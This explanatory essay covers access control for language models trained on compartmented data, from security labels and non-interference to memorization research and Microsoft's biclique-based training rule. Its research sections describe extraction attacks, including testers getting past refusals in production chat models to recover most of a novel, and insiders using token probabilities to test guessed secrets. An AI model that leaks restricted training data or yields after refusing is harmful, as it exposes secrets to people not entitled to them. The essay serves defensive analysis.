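# Need-to-know controls for AI models trained on sensitive data

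## Need-to-know and what training does to it

Need-to-know is the rule that a person sees only the information their task requires, whatever their general clearance. Governments apply it to secrets, and firms apply it to personnel files, source code and unannounced deals. To apply this rule, an organisation sorts its records into compartments, also called security domains, which are sets of records that all require the same permission to read. Software has enforced these divisions fairly well for about fifty years by checking a user's permissions whenever they open a file.

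When an organisation trains a language model on several compartments at once, the model stores what it learns in a single set of numbers, its weights, and everyone who queries the model draws on all of them. This raises the question of whether the organisation can still enforce the boundaries between compartments over what the model has learned. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune (2026) that perhaps one or two hundred people in the intelligence community care deeply about this question. She expects "millions and millions of business people" to face it too, with less at stake. Examples include a law firm that trains an assistant on its case files and a bank that trains one on its due diligence memos.

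### Clearances, compartments and access lists

American security clearances come in three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Besides a clearance, Executive Order 13526 (2009) requires a person to have a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know for the particular information. Information is also divided into compartments that cut across the levels, so two officers with Top Secret clearances may each be barred from the other's files. These restrictions are meant to limit how much any one careless or disloyal person can give away. Firms seldom use levels, but they do use compartments, as when an investment bank keeps its deal team's papers from its traders.

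In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, published a mathematical model of this practice. Every person and every document has a label, which consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. A person may read a document only if the person's label dominates the document's ("no read up"). While reading a document, a person may write only to places whose labels dominate that document's ("no write down"). Without this second rule, Ana could paste a page from a secret file into an open one, and people without clearance could then read it without breaking the first rule.

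Most offices use a simpler mechanism, the access control list (ACL), which is attached to a document and names who may read it. The operating system checks the list each time someone tries to open the document. The list applies to the document rather than to the text inside it, so a paragraph pasted into a new document comes under the new document's list. Both ACLs and Bell–LaPadula labels need an object, such as a file or a database row, to which a permission can be attached. There was little reason to state this requirement before machine learning.

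A hypothetical firm has three compartments and three employees. Ana handles personnel matters for the engineering department. Ben assesses the technology of companies the firm might buy. Chen designs valves.

| | Personnel | Engineering | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | may read | may read | no |
| Ben | no | may read | may read |
| Chen | no | may read | no |

The acquisition files contain a plan to buy a smaller company, Harlow, for 42 million dollars. As is typical of need-to-know, Ana and Ben can each read something the other can't. Neither outranks the other, so sorting users into "more trusted" and "less trusted" won't reproduce the table.

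### What a model keeps of its training data

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's weights determine those probabilities. During training, a program feeds the model passages of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable.

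Suppose the model starts with weights $w_0$ and trains on a personnel record $p$ and then on an engineering record $e$. Write $g(w, r)$ for the gradient, the correction that record $r$ calls for when the weights stand at $w$, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Then

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\, g(w_0, p)$$

$$w_2 = w_1 - \eta\, g(w_1, e)$$

The second line mixes the compartments, because the correction for the engineering record depends on $w_1$, which the personnel record has already altered. As a result, no part of the final weights comes from engineering alone. Subtracting the personnel correction afterwards would not in general give the weights that the engineering record would have produced by itself, because the engineering correction would have been different without the personnel record. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, on batches that usually contain records from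 every source, and a typical step adjusts most of the weights at once.

What remains at the end is a long list of numbers. None of them is a personnel record, and there is nowhere to attach Ana's permission so that it covers what the personnel records taught the model and nothing else. (The records may not be gone, though. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so a question can bring out a passage that no administrator could have located in the weights.)

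Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, the weights must have a label that includes all three compartments, because training reads from all three and writes to the weights. Nobody in the example is cleared for all three, so Ana, Ben and Chen all lose access to the model, including the engineering knowledge that each of them may read.

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take one that a developer has already trained on public text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The equations are the same, but training starts from a better $w_0$. The gain can be large. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, used 50 Reddit forums to stand in for 50 security domains and measured how well GPT-2 predicted text from each. They measured perplexity, which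 is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Average perplexity was 55.5 before fine-tuning and 29.8 after fine-tuning on all 50 forums. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a current model might well gain less. But in-house material contains vocabulary, habits and facts that no public text supplies, and that is still a reason to fine-tune.

One kind of fine-tuning uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small additional set, called an adapter. In the common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a frozen table of weights $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows deep holds 65,536. Despite its small size, an adapter that the firm trains on all three compartments mixes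 them as thoroughly as the full weights would. An adapter trained on personnel files alone is more useful for access control, because it is a separate file that can have its own ACL.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the records out of the model's weights. The documents stay in a store with their ACLs. When Chen asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents that Chen may read and adds them to the model's input for that answer. Tiwari and colleagues grant that existing access controls largely suffice for this. They still argue for training, which they say is better at teaching a model new terminology or a house style, and at merging knowledge from a large body of material. They add that every retrieved page makes the input longer and the answer more expensive.

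### Non-interference

To keep the acquisition files from Chen, a model must do more than avoid quoting them, since it could also reveal their contents by paraphrasing, hinting, or leaning towards certain answers. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a stricter standard for ordinary computer systems, called non-interference. A program meets it if changing only the secrets in its starting state never changes the part of the result that a low-clearance user may see.

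Tiwari and colleagues adapted this to models by putting the training data in the place of the machine's state. Let $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_m\}$ be a training set divided into $m$ security domains. A user's access policy $a \subseteq \{1, \dots, m\}$ is the list of domains that the user may draw on. Write $D =_a D'$ when two training sets agree on all of those domains, that is, when $d_j = d'_j$ for every $j$ in $a$. And let $M_D(a, x)$ be the probability distribution over all possible outputs when a model trained on $D$ receives the query $x$ under the policy $a$. The model satisfies non-interference for $a$ if, for every query $x$,

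$$\forall D, D': \quad D =_a D' \;\Rightarrow\; M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x)$$

In words: changing data that a user may not see changes nothing in what the user gets back.

For Chen, $a$ contains only engineering files. If the firm trains its model twice from the same engineering files, public starting model and random seeds, once with the Harlow plan in the acquisition files and once with those files empty, non-interference requires both models to give Chen identical distributions for every question he could type. If he asks which companies make good valves, and "Harlow" has a probability of 4% in one model and 3% in the other, that violates the standard, even though a single answer would never reveal the difference and the answer contains no secret. Refusals can violate it too. If the model declines to talk about Harlow only when the acquisition files mention the company, Chen learns from a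 refusal that they do. The length of an answer also counts, because the definition covers where the output stops.

An ordinary model takes no access policy and responds to everyone alike. If it satisfies non-interference for Chen, its output can depend only on the engineering files and public text, so Ana, who uses the same model, gets nothing from the personnel files either. An ordinary model can therefore meet the definition only by learning nothing from restricted records, which leaves no reason to train on them. Tiwari and colleagues describe the same dilemma with a company's coding assistant. Training it on every repository may show engineers code they have no right to see, but training it on the shared repositories alone makes it less capable. Avoiding this dilemma requires the model, or the system around it, to behave differently for different users.

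Non-interference restricts which records can affect an answer, but not which facts the answer can contain. It takes the records' labels as given, so if an engineer writes Harlow's price into a design memo, the memo is an engineering record and Chen is allowed to see the price. It also takes the access policy as given, so another part of the system has to verify that the user is Chen and supply the right list. Because the definition covers all queries and all possible training sets, no finite number of test questions can show that a model satisfies it, which is partly why institutions ask for other kinds of proof.

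### Three adversaries

How much protection Chen's employer needs depends on what Chen can get hold of.

The mildest case is a curious insider, Chen, who can only question the model through a chat window and read its replies. He can rephrase, ask again, or type the opening of a document and let the model continue it. If a given secret appears in an answer with probability $p$, he needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is 3,000 attempts if $p$ is one in a thousand and three million if it is one in a million. Logs and query limits therefore help considerably against him. Even if the true figure appears, he may not recognise it among the figures the model invents.

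The risk is greater if the insider also sees token probabilities, which many programming interfaces return along with the text. Chen can then test guesses, using one query for each, instead of waiting for the secret to come up. He can write out "The offer for Harlow is 41 million", then the same sentence with 42 and with 43, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each. A figure that stands out is a clue, though not proof, since models assign higher probabilities to some numbers for reasons unrelated to Harlow. The same comparison can suggest whether a particular record was in the training data at all, an attack called membership inference.

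The most dangerous adversary is someone who has the model's weights, such as a system administrator, a contractor who runs the servers, a thief, or anyone with a copy on a laptop. Their queries aren't logged or limited. They can remove any filter around the model, examine its internal values as it runs, and train it further to recover knowledge its developers suppressed.

Non-interference, as Tiwari and colleagues define it, protects against both the questioner and the insider who sees probabilities, because two identical distributions yield the same text and the same probabilities. It gives no guarantee against someone who holds all the weights, because it constrains only what the model returns under Chen's policy, and that person can run the model on their own machine under any policy they like. To protect the acquisition files from that person, the firm must either withhold every weight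 that those files influenced or show that the influence was too small to matter.

### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified systems could read secret material but did not learn from it, according to *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's summary of that report. The material was in the models' input but not in their weights. Under the plan, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would go into the weights.

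The official described several safeguards. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed. These safeguards are all aimed at outsiders. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a different risk. As Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* paraphrases him, if the whole department shares one model, personnel without the right clearance could get restricted information out of it. They would be in Chen's position, and using an accredited data centre would not prevent that.

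The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already pressing its components to share more data. In the department's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth authorised its chief AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. "Valid purpose" means need-to-know, so the rule survives, but the burden has moved to the components, which must now justify refusing a request from that office within seven days. Hegseth also wanted three million personnel to have access to leading models "at all classification levels".

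Developments since March are easier to document for the use of models on classified networks than for training on classified records. On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers deployment at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its categories for cloud systems that handle classified data, but does not mention training. Level 7 is the stricter of the two. Even for deployment, DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear which of the eight already had full authorisation.

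President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) allows agencies to deploy customised models where commercial ones don't fit their security or mission needs. It also gives defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", which are separately protected parts of a network. The exchanges may matter more for need-to-know, because a model trained on one enclave's records keeps what it learned when it moves to another. It is unclear from the public text whether such models would have trained on classified records, but a classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain the details.

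*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports, based on remarks by Under Secretary Emil Michael, that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute. The article also describes government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, but that platform is for unclassified work. A commentary published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, goes further and says that fine-tuning for the classified world is already happening "behind the air-gapped walls of our nation's digital labs." That may be true, but it is one commentator's claim, and neither the May announcement nor the June memorandum confirms it.

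A smaller but firmer example predates the plan. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories each hold specialised data that they cannot easily share, and in December 2025 Sandia Lab News (2025) described a prototype language model that they had trained jointly. They used federated learning, in which each site trains on its own records, keeps them on site, and sends out only changes to the weights. But the changes from all three laboratories are combined in one shared model, and federated learning by itself does not stop a user at one laboratory from drawing on what the model learned from another's records.

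## How much training data comes back out of a model

A user at one weapons laboratory can learn another laboratory's secrets from their shared model only if training stored those secrets in the weights and a question can bring them out. Researchers have measured both for years, mostly on novels, web pages and old company emails, since they can't publish tests on classified files. The amount of text they recovered ranges from almost nothing to entire books. Much of this variation depends on how often a text appeared in training, how large the model was, and how much of the text the user already had.

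### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a passage if someone could reconstruct it from the model by any means, including studying its weights. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction because a passage can be stored in the weights without ever appearing in an answer. Successful extraction is therefore evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

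The standard test takes 100 tokens from a known training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In the older version the model always picks its most probable next token, so each passage gets a yes or a no. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate how likely the model is to produce the whole continuation. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $j$ tokens, that probability is

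$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts, because the 50 probabilities are multiplied together. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if $p_z$, the probability of reproducing it, is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. To check that luck couldn't produce such values, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

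Exact matching misses a passage if the model changes a single comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that testers can extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, if only exact copies count, and 2.57% if near-copies count too.

Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training data, but that fact can itself be secret. If Chen finds a draft offer to Harlow and can confirm that the firm's model trained on it, he knows the draft is genuine. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, but also to any plain, predictable text. The strongest attacks correct for this by training many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. Testers report the result as an AUC (area under the curve),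 the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

With real text it is hard to separate memory from competence, since a model can finish "the capital of France is" without having memorized any document. Testers get round this with canaries, which are made-up secrets that they plant in the training data a chosen number of times. Because they draw the secret at random, the model can learn it only from the planted copies. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measure the result in bits. If there were $N$ equally likely secrets and the trained model gives the right one probability $p$, then

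$$\text{bits stored} = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 N - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{p}\right)$$

A two-digit code has 100 possible values, so it carries 6.6 bits of information. If the trained model gives the right code a 50% chance, it has stored 5.6 of those bits.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a lot of text and used membership inference to find likely copies of training documents, some of which contained sensitive information. Until then many researchers had assumed that a model trained on so much text would generalise and leak very little. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training data from several models, and found a way around the chat training that normally kept ChatGPT from reciting its training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*,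 describe both as steps towards later targeted attacks. The early work showed that extraction was possible, but the owner of a compartment wants to know whether particular documents can be extracted.

Cooper and colleagues ran the 100-token test on 200 individual books, moving through the text ten characters at a time, with 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which it had trained, but it had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. About 91% of *Harry Potter* was in continuations that the model would produce at least 1% of the time, and 43% was in continuations that it would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta, the figure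 stayed below 0.4% on every model and at every threshold. The team also regenerated the whole *Harry Potter* book almost word for word by starting from its first few words and searching for the most probable text.

Cooper and colleagues had suspected that popular books would be the most extractable, because the web has many copies and quotations of them, and the results broadly support this. They could also extract more with longer prompts. With 50-token prefixes they could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800-token prefixes nearly 80%. A colleague who already has a page or two of a restricted report is therefore better placed to extract the rest than someone who has none of it.

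Commercial chat models add refusals and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter* and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, with no refusals to get past. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. Once the team got past the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. These figures come from the best runs on a book that the team expected models to know well. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, and all four models are now old.

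None of these experiments measured ordinary use of a model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They gave GPT-4o plot summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write each excerpt in the author's style, 100 times per summary. It never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a book.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into full text, using other books as examples, and repeated the test. The tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the test books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors. The 85–90% figures are generous because they pool 100 attempts and count matches as short as five words. In the tests across authors, matches of under ten words made up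 about three quarters of the recovered text. But GPT-4o reproduced more than two thirds of *Coraline* in stretches of over 50 words, which chance can't explain.

The fine-tuning data contained none of this text, so the models must have held it already. Training them on machine-written stories instead brought out very little, so learning the task was not enough to produce the effect. Liu and colleagues also tested the two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta released, one from before chat training and one from after. The earlier version readily reproduced book text, but the chat version reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the chat version recovered most of what had disappeared. A model that never leaks in a chat window may therefore leak a great deal to someone who has its weights or permission to fine-tune it. The same problem arises for knowledge that an organisation tries to remove after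 training.

### How much the weights can hold

Extraction tests find only what the tester thinks to ask for. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead looked for an upper limit on how much a model can store. They trained hundreds of small models, some of them on random strings, which have no grammar or subject to learn, so a model can improve only by storing the strings themselves. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, which would give a model with 8 billion weights room for about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed that far, so a model trained on the web can't store most of its training text.

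By contrast, a firm that fine-tunes on its own files has little data relative to the size of the adapter. Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement on LoRA adapters and found capacities of 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. They estimate that a common size of adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, with about 40 million weights, could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That is enough for over two million ten-digit phone numbers. An adapter could hold every salary in the personnel files and every price in the acquisition files while adding less than 1% to the size of the model.

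Ordinary training uses only part of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions, and it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, although an adapter of that size could probably hold several million. Additions are a special case, though, because a model can calculate the answers instead of storing them. It could reliably predict what the firm plans to pay for Harlow only by storing the figure.

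### Membership inference on large models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of membership inference on language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, they report that several attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to enormous training sets that the models pass over only a few times, and to the lack of a clear line between training documents and similar documents outside the training set.

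To test whether the attacks had simply been too weak, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and ran a strong attack that used 128 comparison models for each target. The attack beat guessing, but after a single pass over a training set of the recommended size, its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every size of model. Repeated passes helped the attacker considerably, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Morris and colleagues similarly predict, from their capacity measurements, that most modern models have trained on too much data for an attacker to tell reliably whether the average record was included.

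Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 records that their attack had rated most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 had been used in training, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But they could not practically extract any of the 713, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A record may therefore be vulnerable to one attack and not the other, so a firm can't substitute a membership test for an extraction test.

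Weak evidence about single documents can also add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that the attacks do work on language models if the attacker pools many documents. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.6 on single documents, its scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the documents are independent. Averaging the scores of $n$ documents makes the gap between training and outside documents $\sqrt{n}$ times as large relative to the noise, so with 100 documents the AUC rises to about 0.99. A department's files overlap, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, someone with a batch of acquisition papers might be able to tell that the model had trained on that compartment, even if they couldn't tell whether it had trained on any one memo.

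### Fine-tuning on private records

Al Sahili and colleagues simulated a firm fine-tuning a model on its own files, using emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target emails that contained a phone number, including each target one to five times. They then gave each model the text before each number and counted how often it produced exactly the right digits.

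| Numbers recovered, by copies in the training data | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |

The single-copy column is the alarming one because deleting duplicates can't protect a record that appears only once. But it may overstate the risk. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models could have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning, and a number in one target email could also appear in the signature of another. Numbers at one company also often share their first six digits, although guessing the last four would still succeed only once in 10,000 tries.

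Al Sahili and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could tell a recalled number from an invented one. Ranking answers by the probability the model gave them separated the two with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models. An insider who sees token probabilities can therefore often recognise a true number.

Canaries avoid the doubts about the Enron test. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on questions about invented staff records, among which they planted random eight-digit identifiers carrying 26.4 bits each. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each identifier that appeared in one training record, 18.9 bits of each that appeared in four, and 23.8 bits of each that appeared in sixteen. The typical chance of getting the right identifier on one try was about 1 in 4 million after one appearance, 1 in 180 after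 four and 1 in 6 after sixteen. A single appearance was therefore nearly harmless here, while in the Enron test it exposed a third or more of the numbers. The two experiments used different models, adapters and kinds of secret, and neither gives a figure that a firm can simply adopt.

The training method also affects how much a model memorizes. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers instead of from the correct text. The adapter stored none of the planted secrets. The model almost never produced one by chance, so there was little to reward.

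*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports hardly any leakage from adapters. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and used plagiarism-detection software to check 1,000 generated samples per model for copying. When each paper appeared 20 times in the data, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50% for a model in which they had retrained all the weights. With LoRA adapters, the rate stayed close to zero, however often the papers appeared and however large the model.

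This result does not necessarily contradict the Enron result, because the two groups ran different tests. Wang and Li let the model write from a blank start, which measures what comes out when nobody is looking for anything in particular. Al Sahili and colleagues gave the model the exact words that came before the secret. An adapter could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Wang and Li also describe LoRA as modifying the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters on those layers stored about a third less than adapters of similar size on the feed-forward layers between them, and on one Qwen model less than a quarter as much. An engineer who moves the adapter to the feed-forward layers to get better answers may therefore increase leakage without meaning to.

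Other settings that look harmless have large effects. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining several training examples into one long sequence cut memorization in LoRA runs so sharply that too little remained to test a defence on. In the LoRA set-up the researchers eventually used, memorization was still substantial after 20 passes over the data.

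Larger models generally memorize more. Al Sahili and colleagues tested models of several sizes on a benchmark of passages that appeared only once in the models' pretraining data. A GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights completed about 20% of them correctly, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, about 71%. The benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so the trend is more informative than the percentages. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that membership inference improves with model size if the amount of data stays fixed. A firm's files don't grow when it switches to a larger model, so each larger model may well memorize more of them. The models in the fine-tuning tests above had at most a few billion weights, far fewer than the models that many organisations now use.

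### Single secrets and repeated topics

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still consider the danger small. In most tests, pretrained models never reproduce the great majority of passages, and an attacker usually can't tell whether the average record was in the training data. Repetition is one of the best-established causes of memorization, and an organisation can delete duplicates before training.

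This is a fair description of models trained once on the web. It is less reassuring for fine-tuning, where a model may train on a small set of files many times, and where forwarded threads, templates and signature blocks repeat the same text. An average is also a poor guide to whether a particular secret will come out. Llama 3.1 70B had a low average but still contained nearly all of *1984*, and a leak of the Harlow price would harm the firm even if nothing else came out.

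The chance that a model leaks a secret also grows with the number of users. If an innocent question had a one-in-a-million chance of bringing out a secret, and three million Defense Department personnel each asked one such question, about three of them would see a secret. Cooper and colleagues raise the same possibility for public models with millions of users.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a Microsoft paper on access control for company AI, that deduplication reduces memorization but guarantees nothing. The usual software looks for repeated strings, but the plan to buy Harlow might appear in board minutes, a valuation, emails to a bank and a draft press release with no long phrase in common. Deduplication would remove none of these documents, and the model would learn the same price from each.

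These experiments don't show how firmly a model stores a fact that appears in its training data in many different wordings, because Al Sahili and colleagues repeated identical emails and Tan and colleagues repeated identical questions. Varied wording could well make leaks more likely, because the model would learn to give the price after many different lead-ins, and Chen would no longer need the exact words that precede it in a document. Bhatt and colleagues warn that models can disclose restricted material in paraphrase, including during routine work such as drafting an email. They base this on other people's research and do not measure how often it happens. The extraction rates in the Enron and book experiments don't measure this either, because those tests count only matching digits or words. They would not count it as a leak if Chen received a paraphrase such as "the firm is about to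 buy a valve maker for a little over 40 million dollars."

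## The view that a model should go only to people cleared for all its training data

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a user should get a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document used to tune it. This rule is meant to make testing for leaks unnecessary, since a firm could test a model for years without finding every paraphrase that might reveal the plan to buy Harlow. Under the rule, Chen could use a model that the firm tuned on its engineering files. If the firm added a single acquisition memo to the training data, he could not use the model at all, however unlikely it was to repeat the memo.

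They argue for such a strict rule because the other defences work only some of the time. A data loss prevention tool, for instance, scans outgoing text for sensitive items such as financial data. It may recognise a salary, but it can't determine whether the model learned that salary from a file this user isn't allowed to open. Developers can also train a model to memorise less, but hiding everything a department knows this way would make the model of little use to the department itself. Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy on similar grounds. They want a check that gives a definite yes or no, and they apply the same check to documents that a system retrieves when a user asks a question.

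### Why the rule removes the leak

Let $T$ be the set of documents in the training data and $U$ the set of people who get the model. The rule is

$$U \subseteq \bigcap_{d \in T} \mathrm{ACL}(d)$$

That is, everyone in $U$ must be on the access list of every document in $T$. The rule does not prevent memorization. A model tuned for Ana might recite the personnel records word for word, but she could already look them up herself.

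The rule also satisfies non-interference. If the firm changes only files that Ana may not read, the training data for her model stays the same, and so do the weights, given the same starting model and random seeds. This is stronger than non-interference, which covers only what a model returns. Ana could therefore take the weights home, remove every filter and train them further without learning anything from the acquisition files. The contractor who runs the server also holds the weights, so he too must have permission to read everything in $T$.

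Governments used a similar arrangement for computers long before language models. When they couldn't rely on a machine to keep its users apart, they ran it at "system high", meaning every user needed a clearance for the most sensitive material on it. American rules also described a stricter "dedicated" mode, in which every user also had to have a need-to-know for everything on the machine. The all-documents rule is closer to dedicated mode, because it depends on permission to read each document and not on a clearance level. Both have the drawback that one sensitive file can shut out most users. If the Pentagon gave one model to all three million of its personnel under this rule, it could train the model only on records that all of them may read, which would exclude all compartmented records.

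### Bicliques

An organisation that adopts the rule has to decide which documents to train a model on and which people may use it. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem, with a line from each document to every employee who may read it. The rule permits a model if every chosen person has a line to every chosen document. Mathematicians call such a fully linked group a *biclique*.

Suppose the firm has 100 personnel documents, 10 engineering documents and 50 acquisition documents. Its main choices are these:

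| Who gets the model | What it trains on | Documents | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chen | engineering | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | engineering, acquisition | 60 | 60 |
| Ana | personnel, engineering | 110 | 110 |

If an administrator already knows who should have the model, a program can go through the documents once and keep those that the whole group may read. If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most links, called the *maximum biclique*. The number of links is the number of users times the number of documents, so it grows with both. In this firm, however, the maximum biclique serves only Ana. The firm would need nine more engineers like Chen before the shared model had the most links, at 120, and that model would still be trained on only ten documents.

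Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between document coverage and entity coverage (an entity is a user or a group of users). Everyone may use the shared model, but it learns from 6% of the firm's documents. Ana's model learns from 69%, but one employee in three may use it. No permitted model can learn from all 160 documents, because nobody may read them all. It is hard to judge how severe the trade-off is in real companies, since Bhatt and colleagues publish no coverage figures from any.

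Finding the maximum biclique is also difficult. The number of possible groups grows from seven with three employees to more than a quadrillion with 50. René Peeters proved in 2003 that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Exact search programs are slow on graphs with many links, which company graphs often have.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that starts from the access lists the company already has:

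1. Take one of the lists, such as the acquisition files' list, which contains only Ben.
2. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read. For Ben that is 60.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Here there is nobody.
4. Drop the result if it has too few users or documents, and otherwise count its links.

The program repeats this for each distinct list and keeps the result with the most links. The firm's three distinct lists give 30, 60 and 110 links, so the shortcut finds the right answer. The minimum sizes in the last step greatly affect the result. If the firm requires at least two users, the program picks the shared model, but if it also requires at least 20 documents, no model qualifies.

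The shortcut can miss the best choice. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen may read one folder of ten documents, and that Ana, Ben and Dana may read another folder of ten. The best biclique gives Ana and Ben all 20 documents, for 40 links. But no access list consists of just Ana and Ben, so the program never tries that pair and instead picks one folder and its three readers, for 30 links. Such a miss reduces coverage but leaks nothing. Bhatt and colleagues expect misses to be uncommon, because a typical company uses a small number of access lists for a very large number of documents.

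### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft, where Bhatt and colleagues work, has built the rule into a product. In May 2025 it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, which lets companies tune models on their own data without a team of data scientists (Microsoft, 2025). Bhatt and colleagues say the product includes a first version of their shortcut.

In the original process, an employee chose files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and then chose the security groups (named lists of staff) that would use the model. According to Microsoft's guide, the service left out any file those groups couldn't open. It also suggested other groups that would let the model learn from more files. A later option in Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning Style Editing agent template (early access preview)* lets employees restrict a model to themselves, so the product supports a one-person model like Ana's.

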